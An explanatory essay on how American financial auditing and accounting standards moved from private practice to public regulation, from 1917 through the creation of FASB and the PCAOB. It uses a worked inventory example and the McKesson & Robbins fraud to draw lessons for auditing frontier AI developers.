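# From private audit standards to public rules: the record in financial markets and the prospects for AI auditing

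## What an audit is and how a private standard becomes a public rule

An audit is an independent examination of a claim or practice against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an outside accountant examines a company's yearly accounts before investors rely on them. Investors cannot inspect the company's warehouse or bank statements themselves, as its managers can. Economists call this imbalance information asymmetry. An audit helps to reduce it by giving investors an independent opinion on the accounts, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2017), the US government's official journal.

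People who use AI systems, and governments that must decide what to permit, are now in much the same position. A developer says that it has tested its newest model for dangerous abilities, or that nobody can steal the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments of the most capable ("frontier") systems rely on public information, while many of the details that would settle such claims are confidential, often for good reason. If so, more disclosure alone cannot settle them, and someone whom outsiders trust has to see the confidential material and report on it.

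Accountants wrote common standards for company accounts, which regulators then recognised, required and finally brought under public oversight. Whether AI auditing can follow the same path depends on what the standards do. A financial audit uses two kinds of standards, which serve different purposes.

### One figure, from the warehouse to the inspector

A hypothetical American company sells pumps. During the year it buys 10,000 at $80 each, then another 10,000 at $100, and sells 10,000. Its balance sheet for 31 December shows inventory of $900,000.

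The managers are responsible for that number, and by publishing it they make several claims. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for companies listed in the United States and inspects their auditors, sorts such claims into five types in *AS 1105*. Here, the managers claim that the pumps exist, that the figure includes all of them, that the amount is right, that the company holds the rights to them, and that the accounts classify and describe them properly.

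Whether the amount is right depends on accounting standards, the rules for how a company measures and presents its finances. In the United States these are called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and a private non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes them. Under FASB (2015), a company that treats its oldest goods as sold first ("first-in, first-out") must report inventory at the lower of cost and net realizable value. The Journal of Accountancy defines net realizable value as the estimated selling price less the predictable costs of finishing and disposing of the goods.

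This method treats the $80 pumps as sold, and the 10,000 that remain cost $1,000,000. Suppose prices have since fallen, and the managers expect to sell each pump for $96 and spend $6 on selling it. Net realizable value is then $90 a pump, so the company reports the remaining pumps at $900,000 and records the other $100,000 as a loss in the same period.

Accounting standards serve comparability, the property that the same facts are reported alike and different facts differently, whoever reports them. They achieve it only in part. FASB's 2015 rule does not cover companies that treat their newest goods as sold first ("last-in, first-out"). Such a company carries the remaining pumps at $80 and, provided replacements still cost at least that much, reports $800,000 for the same pumps on the same shelves. International standards rule this out: ICAEW's *IAS 2 Inventories*, a summary by the English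 chartered accountants' institute, lists only first-in, first-out and weighted average cost as permitted methods. On measurement the two systems have come close, since the 

 term "market" in the older American rule, which according to IAS Plus' *Heads Up* could stand for any of three amounts, gave way in 2015 to net realizable value, the test that the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 2 Inventories* also applies. Respondents had warned FASB, the Journal of Accountancy reports, that the change could prove costly for last-in, first-out companies. Those companies stayed on the old rule.

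Auditing standards, by contrast, set out what work an auditor must do before accepting the company's figure for what its pumps are worth, and how to report the result. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2510*, the auditor of a company that counts its stock once a year must ordinarily attend the count, watch how the staff carry it out, and perform tests. Checking the books is never enough to establish quantities. If some of the pumps are in another firm's warehouse, the auditor ordinarily obtains written confirmation from that firm. If those goods are a significant share of the company's assets, the auditor does more, such as observing a count there.

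Counting the pumps shows that they exist but provides little evidence of their value. To check the value, the auditor might compare the $100 cost with suppliers' invoices and look up what pumps sold for in January. The PCAOB also ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained second-hand, and evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is more reliable than the company's own files. Answers from the company's staff are never sufficient evidence by themselves.

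Auditors do not check every pump to the dollar, so they have to decide which errors matter. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test of materiality from the US Supreme Court: a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Auditors express this threshold as a sum of money for the accounts as a whole, then set a lower limit for each account so that small errors do not add up to a large one. If the limit for inventory is $40,000, a miscount of 50 pumps, worth $4,500, would not affect the auditor's opinion by its size alone, but it might still matter if the missing pumps had gone to a director's brother.

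Both kinds of standard appear in the auditor's report. For an unqualified, or "clean", opinion, the PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires the auditor to state that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position under a named accounting framework, and that the audit followed PCAOB standards. The opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so readers get no separate opinion on the pumps, even if the pumps were unusually hard to value and the auditor describes that difficulty in the report.

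Assurance is the degree of confidence that such a report gives its readers. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires "reasonable" assurance, a high but not absolute level, that the accounts are free of material misstatement from error or fraud. "Limited" assurance is lower. An accountant who gives it does less work, mostly inquiries and comparisons of figures, and typically reports only finding nothing to suggest a material problem.

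An audit is worth little if the auditor is beholden to the company's managers. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance, so a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances must be able to regard the auditor as capable of impartial judgment. The usual arrangement, in which the company hires and pays its own auditor ("auditee pays"), is in tension with that requirement.

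Finally, someone inspects the auditor's work. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and concluded that in eight of them the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. They looked at inventory in 20 audits and found such failings in two. KPMG had not tested whether a health care company's finished goods and certain other stock were valued at actual cost, and it had not tested any of a consumer goods company's internal controls for ensuring that certain recorded inventory existed.

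The inspectors judge the audit work against auditing standards, which govern the auditor's procedures and report, while accounting standards govern the managers' number. Neither finding therefore means that the inventory figure was wrong. The inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public filings but have no direct access to the company's books, and they identified no incorrect opinion among the eight. They chose most of the 64 audits for their risk, so eight in 64 is not KPMG's general failure rate.

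If the pump company also sells shares abroad, the authorities there may accept the American audit report without having the work repeated, which is called interoperability. Interoperability does not require comparability, because two countries can accept each other's reports even when their companies value identical pumps differently.

### Evaluations, certificates and inspections

In AI, people use the word "audit" for several activities that lack one or more of these parts. A model evaluation measures something about a system, such as how many hacking tasks in a set it completes, and produces a score. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or its developer, and verification as checking a specific claim. An audit can draw on both, using an evaluation score much as a financial audit uses a stock count, but it also needs a qualified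 examiner, systematic evidence and a conclusion on whether a claim is accurate or a standard is met.

Criteria are harder to find for AI audits. The pump company's auditor can look up FASB's rule, whereas an AI auditor may have only the developer's own safety policy. Checking a developer against its own policy can still be an audit, but it won't make two developers comparable, because the one with the weaker policy has the easier test. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing depends on a meaningful set of safety and security standards.

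Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer provides. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks or a few months and relies heavily on what the company supplies, while an AAL-4 audit is meant to detect active deception. The two lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud, and Brundage and colleagues considered the two upper levels not yet feasible in January 2026. Reasonable assurance in a financial audit is supposed to cover fraud, so an ordinary listed company's accounts are meant to get a kind of assurance that no AI audit could yet offer.

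Certification produces a certificate or mark showing that a product or organisation meets a standard, and an audit may supply the evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a related procedure in the European Union's AI Act. Before certain high-risk systems go on the market, a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state designates, examines their technical documentation and development procedures and decides whether the systems meet the Act's requirements. The buyer sees a CE mark, whereas a financial audit gives investors a signed opinion and the basis for it.

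In a government inspection, officials use legal powers to examine a company, and the company does not choose its examiner. China's 2023 rules for generative AI provide for security assessments and inspections of services with significant public influence, according to Verma and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit enough experts or keep pace with the technology, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. Several of them have an interest in this arrangement because they work for organisations that assess AI developers, but financial auditing divides the work in the same way.

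### The American arrangement in 2024

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on communications policy, has described that division of labour as a possible model for AI. According to its *Financial Assurance* (March 2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversees two standard setters with different legal positions.

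FASB writes the accounting standards, and the SEC recognises them as "generally accepted". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets conditions for this recognition, including that the standard setter be capable of improving financial reporting and investor protection. The SEC keeps the power to write accounting standards itself. The PCAOB, a non-profit corporation created by the same Act, sets the auditing standards, and the SEC approves its rules, standards and budget. So the definition of the pumps' value comes from a private body the regulator recognises, and the duty to attend the count comes from a body Congress created. The PCAOB was still operating in late 2026. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a reorganisation that November.

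NTIA judged the structure "relatively effective" and acknowledged that the structure has critics, but offered no figures. PwC, which sells audits, gave the strongest endorsement NTIA quotes, calling financial reporting the "gold standard" for reliable company information.

### Five forms of adoption

Adoption is any act by which a public authority gives a private standard legal effect. It takes at least five forms.

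| Form | What the authority does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal reliance | Accepts work done to the standard, with no rule that names it | The SEC looked to the private sector for accounting standards, though it had the power to write its own |
| Formal recognition of the standard setter | Names a private body whose standards will count | In 2003 the SEC reaffirmed FASB as the designated setter of accounting standards |
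| Reference in a rule | Cites the standard in a law or regulation and so makes it binding | Many American states enforce the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes |
| Presumption of compliance | Leaves the standard voluntary, but presumes that whoever follows it meets the law | The EU's AI Act attaches this presumption to officially listed European standards |
| Takeover by a public body | Adopts the text and controls later changes | The PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's auditing standards in 2003 |

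The forms differ most in who can change the rule afterwards. Recognition leaves the drafting with the private body, so a revision by FASB can apply to every listed company without a new law. A reference in a rule often fixes one edition, which remains the legal requirement until somebody updates the citation. Under a presumption of compliance, a company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that it meets the law.

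A public body that takes over a standard controls its text but may be slow to change it. According to the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB adopted the profession's standards on the auditor's general duties as an interim measure in 2003 and replaced them with AS 1000 only in 2024. The PCAOB also adopted the rule on attending stock counts as an interim standard in 2003. It describes that rule's requirements as some of the oldest in its standards and has a project under way to consider revising them.

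## American auditing standards, 1917 to 1948

American auditors took on a general duty to attend inventory counts only in 1939, in response to a large fraud. By then most listed companies had employed auditors for years, although no general federal law required them to until 1933. Audits became common before there was agreement on what an auditor must do, and that agreement came mainly from accountants themselves.

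### Audits before the law

Railroads were the first private businesses to need capital on a very large scale, and they raised it from investors around the world who would never see the track. *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, traces most of the basic techniques of modern accounting to this separation of investors from managers. English investors who grew uneasy about their American companies consulted English accountants because the United States barely had an accounting profession, according to the PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*.

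Managers had their own reason to pay for an audit. Investors pay less for shares when they expect managers to waste or pocket their money, so a manager who can reassure them raises capital more cheaply. Auditors also have a reason to be honest, since one who goes easy on a single client risks his reputation with the others. If these incentives are strong enough, companies should buy audits without being required to.

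In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) used software to find auditors' statements in the scanned annual reports of 1,528 American companies up to 1940. Fewer than 30% of the companies had an auditor in 1900. By 1933, the year before the federal mandate for annual audits, about 80% had one.

In an earlier study of the New York Stock Exchange alone, the economist George Benston found that 82% of listed companies had auditors in 1926 and 94% in 1934. The 1926 figure better shows what companies did voluntarily, because by 1934 the Exchange itself required audits. On either figure, few companies on the main exchange had to hire an auditor for the first time because of the law.

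Across all markets, the average audit rate was 15.6 percentage points higher after 1934 than before. But the rate had been climbing for decades, and the increase shrank to four to six points when Bourveau and colleagues adjusted for that trend. They also compared companies under the mandate with two groups outside it. The gap was 5.7 points for the comparison with companies traded off the exchanges and 7.9 points for the comparison with transport companies, but neither result was statistically significant. Companies that the mandate forced to get audits did not gain measurably in market value or ease of trading compared with those that already had auditors.

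The mandate may have raised trust in every company at once, which a comparison between companies would not detect. Bourveau and colleagues think this unlikely because shares outside the regulated exchanges followed similar trends. Their sample also leaves out companies whose reports never reached the archives, so the 80% figure may be too high for the market as a whole. Still, there is fairly strong evidence that the law did little to increase the number of audits.

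An audit rate is a much better measure of how common audits were than of how good they were, because it counts signed reports, and in the 1920s the amount of work behind a signature could vary widely. Robert Montgomery's *Auditing Theory and Practice*, the leading American textbook, had reached its fourth edition by 1933. Yet *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen 1978) found no evidence that accountants outside Montgomery's own firm followed it.

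### A lender's guide becomes a listing rule

The first widely circulated guidance came out of bank lending, because banks wanted some assurance that a borrower was in no worse shape than its balance sheet suggested. In 1917 the Federal Reserve published a guide to examining balance sheets that the accountants' national institute had drafted. The institute revised it in 1929 as *Verification of Financial Statements* and again in 1936 as *Examination of Financial Statements by Independent Public Accountants*. According to testimony in *Investment Trusts and Investment Companies* (1940), the record of a Senate hearing, every edition left auditors free to depart from the outline where a case called for it, and they might also have to do more than it suggested.

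These origins affected what auditors looked for. Lenders worry about overstated assets but have little reason to worry about understated ones. An audit that followed the 1929 guide would not necessarily reveal profits that a company had hidden by charging too much to expenses, or theft by its employees. A shareholder could lose money from either, for instance by selling shares for too little because the accounts understated the company's profits.

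The New York Stock Exchange nevertheless adopted the lender's guide as its minimum for audits for shareholders, as the letters collected in the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934) show. From April 1932 the Exchange asked companies applying for a listing to promise annual audits. In January 1933 its president, Richard Whitney, announced that from July applicants would also need an independent accountant's certificate for their latest accounts, based on an audit at least as extensive as the 1929 guide indicated. A private exchange thus made a voluntary guide a condition of listing, much as a legislature makes a private code binding by citing it in a statute. Railroads, where American accounting had begun, were exempt if they reported to their federal regulator and had no regular auditor.

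Whitney then asked listed companies to find out from their auditors whether existing audits met this standard. Nine leading firms sent a joint reply in February, within seven weeks of the Exchange's setting the standard. They supported the general idea of the guide but said its drafters had been thinking of small and medium-sized borrowers. Staff at large companies checked one another's work, so the firms relied on those internal checks and did less detailed testing themselves. They believed that the two together protected investors at least as well. They conceded that ordinary audits did not go as far as the guide on the income account.

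The auditors' defence was that an audit that guarded against every risk would be far too expensive, so somebody had to decide which risks were worth paying to avoid. This is a reasonable argument, and auditors still use it to plan their work. But they also had an interest in making it, because guarding against more risks would have increased their work and liability.

The Exchange accepted most of it. Its listing committee agreed that outside auditors should not repeat a large company's own checking of cash, but wanted them to take "a definite responsibility" for satisfying themselves that the company's controls would stop any major theft. The institute's committee, under George O. May of Price Waterhouse, replied in December 1933 that auditors already inquired into those controls. It said that if auditors still missed a theft, they would accept blame for an error of judgement but no financial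 responsibility.

The correspondence ended in January 1934 with a standard form of report. In it, the auditor stated that he had "examined or tested accounting records of the Company and other supporting evidence" and had obtained explanations from its officers, but had not made a detailed audit of the transactions. He then gave his opinion that the accounts "fairly present" the company's position under accepted accounting principles. Before approving the form, the Exchange showed it to the Controllers Institute, an association of the corporate officers who kept the accounts under audit, and adopted a small change the Institute suggested. The Exchange also circulated some broad accounting principles that May's committee had proposed.

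Investors could now compare one auditor's report with another's, and today's "present fairly" opinion comes from this wording. But most of the evidence mentioned in the report came from the company.

### Why Congress left audits to private accountants

While these letters were going back and forth, Congress was drafting a law on the sale of new securities. The bill before the Senate banking committee in 1933 contemplated government audits of the companies that issued them. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants and a member of May's committee, argued before the Senate committee for private auditors instead.

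Carter told the senators that 85% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. He argued that auditors who had known a company for 20 years could examine it faster and more cheaply than officials starting afresh. When a senator suggested that the government might hire five or six hundred of the accountants, Carter doubted that they would leave their practices and said Washington would need more buildings. He also worried that the public would rely too heavily on accounts that the government had checked. Carter answered "our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

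Wiesen read the transcripts and disagreed with the SEC's later claim that the Senate committee had inquired thoroughly and considered the alternatives at length. The senators had to hear the 85% figure twice. The chairman hurried Carter along after less than eight pages of testimony, and nobody worked out how the proposed registration fees would pay for government audits of any depth. Robert Healy, chief counsel of the agency that would administer the law, said he did not know what auditors did when they examined a company. The committee hardly discussed independence, although government auditors would have removed the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors.

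Senators also raised the idea of federal licences for auditors in 1933 and 1934, but dropped it. Congress chose private auditors largely because they already existed and the government had no workable plan to replace them. The choice is therefore weak evidence that anyone had compared the two systems and found the private one better, though Carter's argument about cost and experience may well have been right.

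The Securities Act of 1933 required audited accounts when a company registered new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and allowed it to require audits of annual reports, which it did by the end of the year.

### From Ultramares to section 11

The accountants kept the work, but it now carried a legal risk that they had escaped two years earlier. Fred Stern & Company, a New York rubber importer, had borrowed money using a balance sheet that the accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified. The balance sheet listed customers' debts that did not exist, and Stern was insolvent. One of the lenders, the Ultramares Corporation, sued the auditors.

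In January 1931 New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not recover for ordinary negligence, because it had dealt with Stern and had no contract with the auditors. The court reasoned that otherwise a single careless mistake might expose an accountant to claims of unknown size from people he had never heard of. A lender could still sue for fraud, which the court said a jury might infer from gross negligence. The judges thought any wider duty would be so "revolutionary" that it should come from legislation.

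Accountants read the case as a warning. In 1931 the institute had the word "certify" removed from the usual report so that readers would understand they were getting an opinion. Bourveau and colleagues found the same change in their sample, with auditors increasingly giving an opinion on whether accounts followed accepted principles instead of vouching for the company's financial position. Congress still put the word "certified" in both securities acts.

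Section 11 of the 1933 Act let buyers of new securities sue the auditor over the accounts in a registration statement, the document that a company files before it sells the securities. A buyer needed no contract with the auditor and did not have to prove carelessness. If the certified accounts contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission, the auditor was liable unless he could show that he had made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts. Directors could largely rely on the auditor for the accounts, but the auditor had no other expert to rely on. English law did not make experts liable for their misstatements in this way until 1948.

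May called the liability "unduly drastic" because much of what looks like fact in a balance sheet is judgement. His objection had some force, but the Act's defence of reasonable investigation left room for honest errors of judgement. The harder problem was that the Act did not define a reasonable investigation. William O. Douglas, one of the Act's draftsmen, and his co-author George Bates listed some open questions in a law review that same year, including whether an accountant could rely on "an officer's certificate of inventory".

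### McKesson and Robbins

In December 1938, a fraud came to light at McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company with shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The company's president, known as F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had been convicted of earlier swindles. Three of his brothers, also using false names, helped him.

McKesson's books showed purchases of crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who supposedly stored the goods in their own warehouses until McKesson sold them. A sales agent supposedly found customers abroad and had the goods shipped directly to them, so nothing needed to pass through McKesson's premises. The suppliers and the agent were shams, and Musica's group produced their invoices, shipping notices and letters on printed stationery. When the group recorded a fake sale, it replaced the nonexistent stock in the books with a debt that no customer owed.

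The SEC's figures for McKesson & Robbins at the end of 1937 were about $10 million of fictitious inventory and $9 million of fictitious receivables, more than a fifth of the company's reported total assets of about $87 million. Time's *After McKesson's* put the fictitious inventory at $18 million, which was too high.

The auditor was Price Waterhouse, May's firm. Its staff checked that the purchase and sales documents agreed with the books and obtained assurances from the company's managers about the stock. They did not visit the Canadian warehouses or write to the customers who supposedly owed the money. The procedure tested whether the records were consistent with one another, but the conspirators had written all of them.

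Price Waterhouse could say that the profession required nothing more. According to the SEC, as cited by Wiesen, accountants generally recommended inspecting stock and writing to debtors to confirm their debts, and many did both, but neither was required. Walter Staub, another leading accountant of the time, agreed that until 1939 an auditor could give a clean report without confirming debts. Section 11 had been in force for six years by then and had not changed this. The threat of a lawsuit gives auditors a reason to be careful, but each firm still has to guess what a court will expect, and a firm that does more than its rivals has to charge for the extra work.

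The SEC ordered public hearings on 29 December 1938. Less than five months later, on 9 May 1939, the institute's council adopted *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939), a report by its committee on auditing, and the members approved a modified version in September. Auditors were now expected to attend and test the count where inventory was material, as the pump company's auditor does today, and to write directly to debtors where receivables were material. Both duties applied wherever they were "practicable and reasonable".

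Goods held by outside warehouses were the obvious weak point, given how Musica had worked. Here too the institute's procedure was close to the present one. Auditors were to get written confirmation from the custodian and make further inquiries if the amounts were significant. The further inquiries matter because a letter sent to a sham warehouse would have reached the conspirators, who could have confirmed any quantity.

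The SEC reported in December 1940, more than a year after the profession had changed its procedures. *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarizes the 501-page report. The commission found that, in form, the audit had broadly matched what accountants then considered mandatory, but it blamed the auditors for lacking the vigilance and curiosity that the available evidence called for. On this view, adding procedures could fix the weakness of the accepted ones but not the overly mechanical way the auditors had carried them out.

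The commission considered writing detailed audit rules but decided against it while the profession seemed willing to keep improving. It recommended that shareholders elect the auditors, to reduce managers' influence over them. The commission's power to prescribe auditing standards was debatable. Wiesen quotes one commentator who stressed that neither securities act expressly granted this power, and others who assumed the commission had it.

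In the published version of *Public company auditing around the securities exchange act* (2025), Bourveau and colleagues conclude that regulation in this period seemingly only codified existing practice. This is persuasive for the number of audits but fits the McKesson case less well. Accountants wrote the new procedures, but they did so during a federal investigation, while newspapers were asking how they had missed such a fraud. Good practice had existed for years without becoming compulsory, and the institute probably would not have made it compulsory in the spring of 1939 without that pressure.

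### Seven years without a definition

In February 1941 the SEC amended its rules to require auditors to state in their reports whether the audit followed "generally accepted auditing standards applicable in the circumstances". It announced the change in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), a series it had begun in 1937 for opinions on accounting principles. It had given auditing much less attention. Healy, by then an SEC commissioner, recalled in 1937 that the staff had struggled even to find a definition of "audit".

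No document titled "generally accepted auditing standards" existed. An auditor signing the statement in 1941 could point to the 1936 guide, the 1939 procedures, textbooks and the practices of reputable firms. Read this way, the phrase meant custom, and the rule barred auditors from using it to justify leaving out procedures that independent accountants ordinarily employed. But custom had been Price Waterhouse's best defence, and a standard based on custom would allow auditors to skip warehouse inspections if every firm omitted them.

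The SEC explained that the phrase covered both the normal procedures and their application with professional competence by properly trained people, which it had found missing at McKesson. Two auditors could attend the same inventory count and follow the same procedure, but if only one noticed that the boxes at the back were empty, the SEC could say that the other had not met the standard.

This was a sensible aim but difficult to apply. Readers of a report could not tell how the auditor understood the words, and the auditor judged his own compliance until something went wrong. William Werntz, the SEC's chief accountant, had complained in 1939 that the commission usually did not know how auditors did their work, and that the cases it did see reached it after the damage was done. The 1941 rule gave the commission no inspectors. Asking an AI auditor today to follow "accepted" or "best" practice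 creates much the same difficulty.

Accepted standards did have a fairly definite meaning for inventory and receivables. After 1939, an auditor who stayed away from an inventory count without a good reason would have had trouble claiming to have met them, because the institute's members had voted on the matter. On most other questions, such as how many transactions to test or how far to trust a company's internal checks, the standard was whatever a competent colleague would have been prepared to defend.

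The institute's committee on auditing published a tentative statement of nine standards in October 1947, and the institute's members approved it in September 1948. Three standards required the auditor to have adequate training, keep an independent attitude and exercise due care. Three required the auditor to plan the work and supervise assistants, study the company's internal controls, and gather enough sound evidence to support an opinion. The other three required the auditor's report to state whether the accounts followed accepted accounting principles and whether the company had applied them consistently, and to point out any inadequate disclosure.

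The standards were short and general. The standard on evidence listed inspection, observation, inquiry and confirmation as the means of obtaining it, reflecting the lessons of McKesson, but left the auditor to decide how much evidence was enough. The institute kept specific procedures in separate statements, which it could revise without changing the standards.

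## Accounting standards and the SEC since 1938

The auditing standards of 1948 required an auditor to say whether a company's accounts followed accepted accounting principles, so someone had to define those principles. Congress had given the SEC the power to do so. *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021) quotes the 1934 provision, which lets the commission prescribe how companies value their assets, calculate depreciation and separate recurring from one-off income. The commission has left most of this work to private bodies.

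### Substantial authoritative support

George O. May of Price Waterhouse opposed imposing uniform accounting methods. In 1932 his committee told the New York Stock Exchange that, within wide limits, it mattered little to investors which accounting rules a company chose, provided that they knew the rules and the company followed them consistently. This works tolerably well for an investor following one company from year to year, but it is less useful for choosing between two companies, because knowing that their methods differ does not show what either would have reported under the other's.

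Carman Blough, the SEC's first chief accountant, argued that the commission had neither the time nor the resources to develop accounting standards, according to the SEC Historical Society. Zeff's timeline, *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004*, records that the commissioners voted narrowly to rely on the private sector.

The SEC announced its policy on accounting principles in April 1938. Under the policy, as quoted by King (1950), the SEC would presume accounts to be misleading if they followed principles with no "substantial authoritative support", even if the company disclosed what it had done. If a method had such support but the SEC disagreed with it, the company could keep its figures and explain the difference in a note, unless the SEC had already published its own position.

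The policy spared the SEC from writing a rule for every transaction, and it stopped companies from using a footnote to make up for bad accounting. But the commission did not say whose support counted, and two conflicting methods could both have support. The 1941 rule on "generally accepted auditing standards" had a similar gap.

### Two part-time committees

The accountants' institute set out to supply the missing authority through its Committee on Accounting Procedure, which began issuing bulletins in 1939 under pressure from the SEC's chief accountant. The committee's members were practising accountants and three academics, all serving part-time with a small research staff. Where respectable companies followed different practices, the committee often allowed both.

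Inventory was one such case. Congress let companies treat their newest goods as sold first when calculating tax, but only if they did the same in their published accounts. In 1947 the committee accepted that method alongside first-in, first-out and average cost, mainly because the tax law allowed it. The pump company can therefore still report either $900,000 or $800,000 for the same pumps.

Earle King, a later SEC chief accountant, noted that auditors' reports invariably referred to generally accepted accounting principles. King (1951) asked where anyone could find a comprehensive and authoritative statement of them. Leonard Spacek, managing partner of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, spent much of the 1950s criticising the committee for allowing so many alternatives.

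In 1959 the institute replaced the committee with the Accounting Principles Board, which was also part-time. Charles Horngren, an academic who served on the board for five years, complained that the SEC behaved like top management and the board like lower management, which "does an enormous amount of work for no salary". Critics called the board timid. Horngren thought the basic reason was that it could never be sure of the SEC's support. The board had already learned this from an earlier experience with a tax credit.

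### The investment credit, 1962 to 1964

In October 1962 Congress gave companies a credit against income tax for buying new equipment, a measure the Kennedy administration had sponsored to encourage investment. The credit was worth the same however a company kept its books, but accountants had to decide which year's profit it belonged to. Some saw it as a cut in tax for the year of purchase, while others saw a discount on the equipment, which the company should recognise gradually as it used the equipment.

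The board chose the discount view in December, with 14 of its 20 members in favour. All six dissenters would also have allowed a second method, according to *Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements* (Barr, 1963), a paper by the SEC's chief accountant at the time. Accountants called this second method the "48–52%" method.

The name of the dissenters' method comes from the credit's tax treatment under the 1962 Act. The Act required a company to subtract the credit from the machine's cost for tax purposes, so the company lost future tax deductions equal to the credit. At a 52% tax rate, every $100 of credit led to $52 of extra tax later and left a lasting gain of $48. Under the dissenters' method, the company recorded the $48 as profit at once and held back the $52 to meet the later tax.

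Suppose a company earns $200,000 a year after tax. It buys a machine that will last ten years and earns it a tax credit of $100,000. The lasting gain is $48,000. The board's method adds $4,800 to profit in each of the ten years, while the 48–52% method adds all $48,000 in the first year.

| Method | Profit in year 1 | Profit in each of years 2 to 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the machine's life (the board's choice) | $204,800 | $204,800 | $2,048,000 |
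| 48–52% | $248,000 | $200,000 | $2,048,000 |

The tax payments are identical in both rows, yet the second company appears 21% more profitable in its first year.

According to the SEC Historical Society, four of the dissenters came from the eight largest accounting firms, and three of them announced that their firms would not follow the board. Government and industry also objected, arguing that companies would invest less if they could not show the credit in profits immediately. This argument is odd because the credit saved companies the same amount of money however they reported it, but a manager whom shareholders judge on this year's profit might well invest less.

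On 10 January 1963, in response to inquiries about the credit, the SEC (1963) accepted both methods. Companies could take the full credit into profit at once only if they were in regulated industries and their regulators authorised or required it. The commission had heard arguments on whether to support only the board's method, and decided that the dissenters also had a valid case. Barr added that an auditor who approved the other method had to justify the departure and consider qualifying his report. By June, Barr knew of only one report qualified on this point.

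In the Revenue Act of 1964, Congress stopped the credit from reducing the machine's cost for tax purposes, so the whole $100,000 became a lasting gain. In March the board gave way and let companies recognize the full credit immediately as an alternative to its own method. The example company could now report either $210,000 every year, or $300,000 in the first year and $200,000 after that, which widened the first-year gap to 43%.

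The board explained that its authority depended on general acceptance. By that reasoning, a few large firms could defeat a standard by refusing to follow it. Spacek, by then a board member, dissented, saying he found no concern for the investor in anything the board or the SEC had written. Both methods were defensible, but investors would have been better off if every company had been required to use the same one, whichever it was.

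The board tried again in 1967 and 1971. The second time, Congress passed a law under which no taxpayer had to use any particular method for the credit in accounts subject to regulation by a federal agency.

### The move to a full-time board

In March 1971 the institute, by then the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), appointed a seven-man group to study how the profession should establish accounting principles. The group's report, AICPA (1972), recommended replacing the Accounting Principles Board with an independent body, and FASB took over in 1973 with full-time members and far more money.

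The SEC also changed its own policy in 1973. Its *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* repeated the 1938 test and finally specified whose support counted. The SEC would treat FASB's standards as having substantial authoritative support, and practices contrary to them as having none. It would therefore presume that accounts departing from a FASB standard were misleading, even if a footnote disclosed the departure. The only exception was for unusual circumstances in which following the standard would itself mislead readers.

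If the SEC had taken this position in January 1963, the three firms that defied the board would have had to persuade the commission to overrule it publicly. Instead, they could treat the board's opinion as one view among several. FASB's better staffing probably helped it win respect, but its standards became hard to ignore because the SEC was prepared to reject accounts that departed from them.

### What recognition requires

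For almost 30 years this arrangement rested on the SEC's own policy. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put conditions for it into law, and in April 2003 the SEC (2003) found that FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, met them.

One condition concerns the standard setter's funding. Under section 109 of the Act, companies that issue securities pay an annual fee to support it. The SEC, which reviews the fee, says it is meant to provide independent and stable funding and cannot exceed the standard setter's recoverable budget expenses. A company that dislikes a new standard still has to pay its share. An AI standards body that relied on voluntary contributions from developers would not have this protection.

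The law also limits the accounting profession's control. The standard setter must be a private body with trustees who serve the public interest, and most of them must have had no association with a public accounting firm for at least two years. The trustees choose FASB's members. In 2003 FASB had seven full-time members, who served five-year terms and could be reappointed once. The SEC expects notice of planned appointments and a chance to comment, but the foundation makes the decision. The foundation has named Hillary Salo as FASB's next chair, starting in July 2027 (Cohn 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*).

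Due process slows standard-setting because FASB publishes its proposals and invites comments before it adopts a major standard. Wirick and Gibbons (1994) called its pronouncements "pragmatic and political" because FASB looks for positions that enough people can accept. Consultation lets companies point out where a rule would not work, but also gives them time to organise against it.

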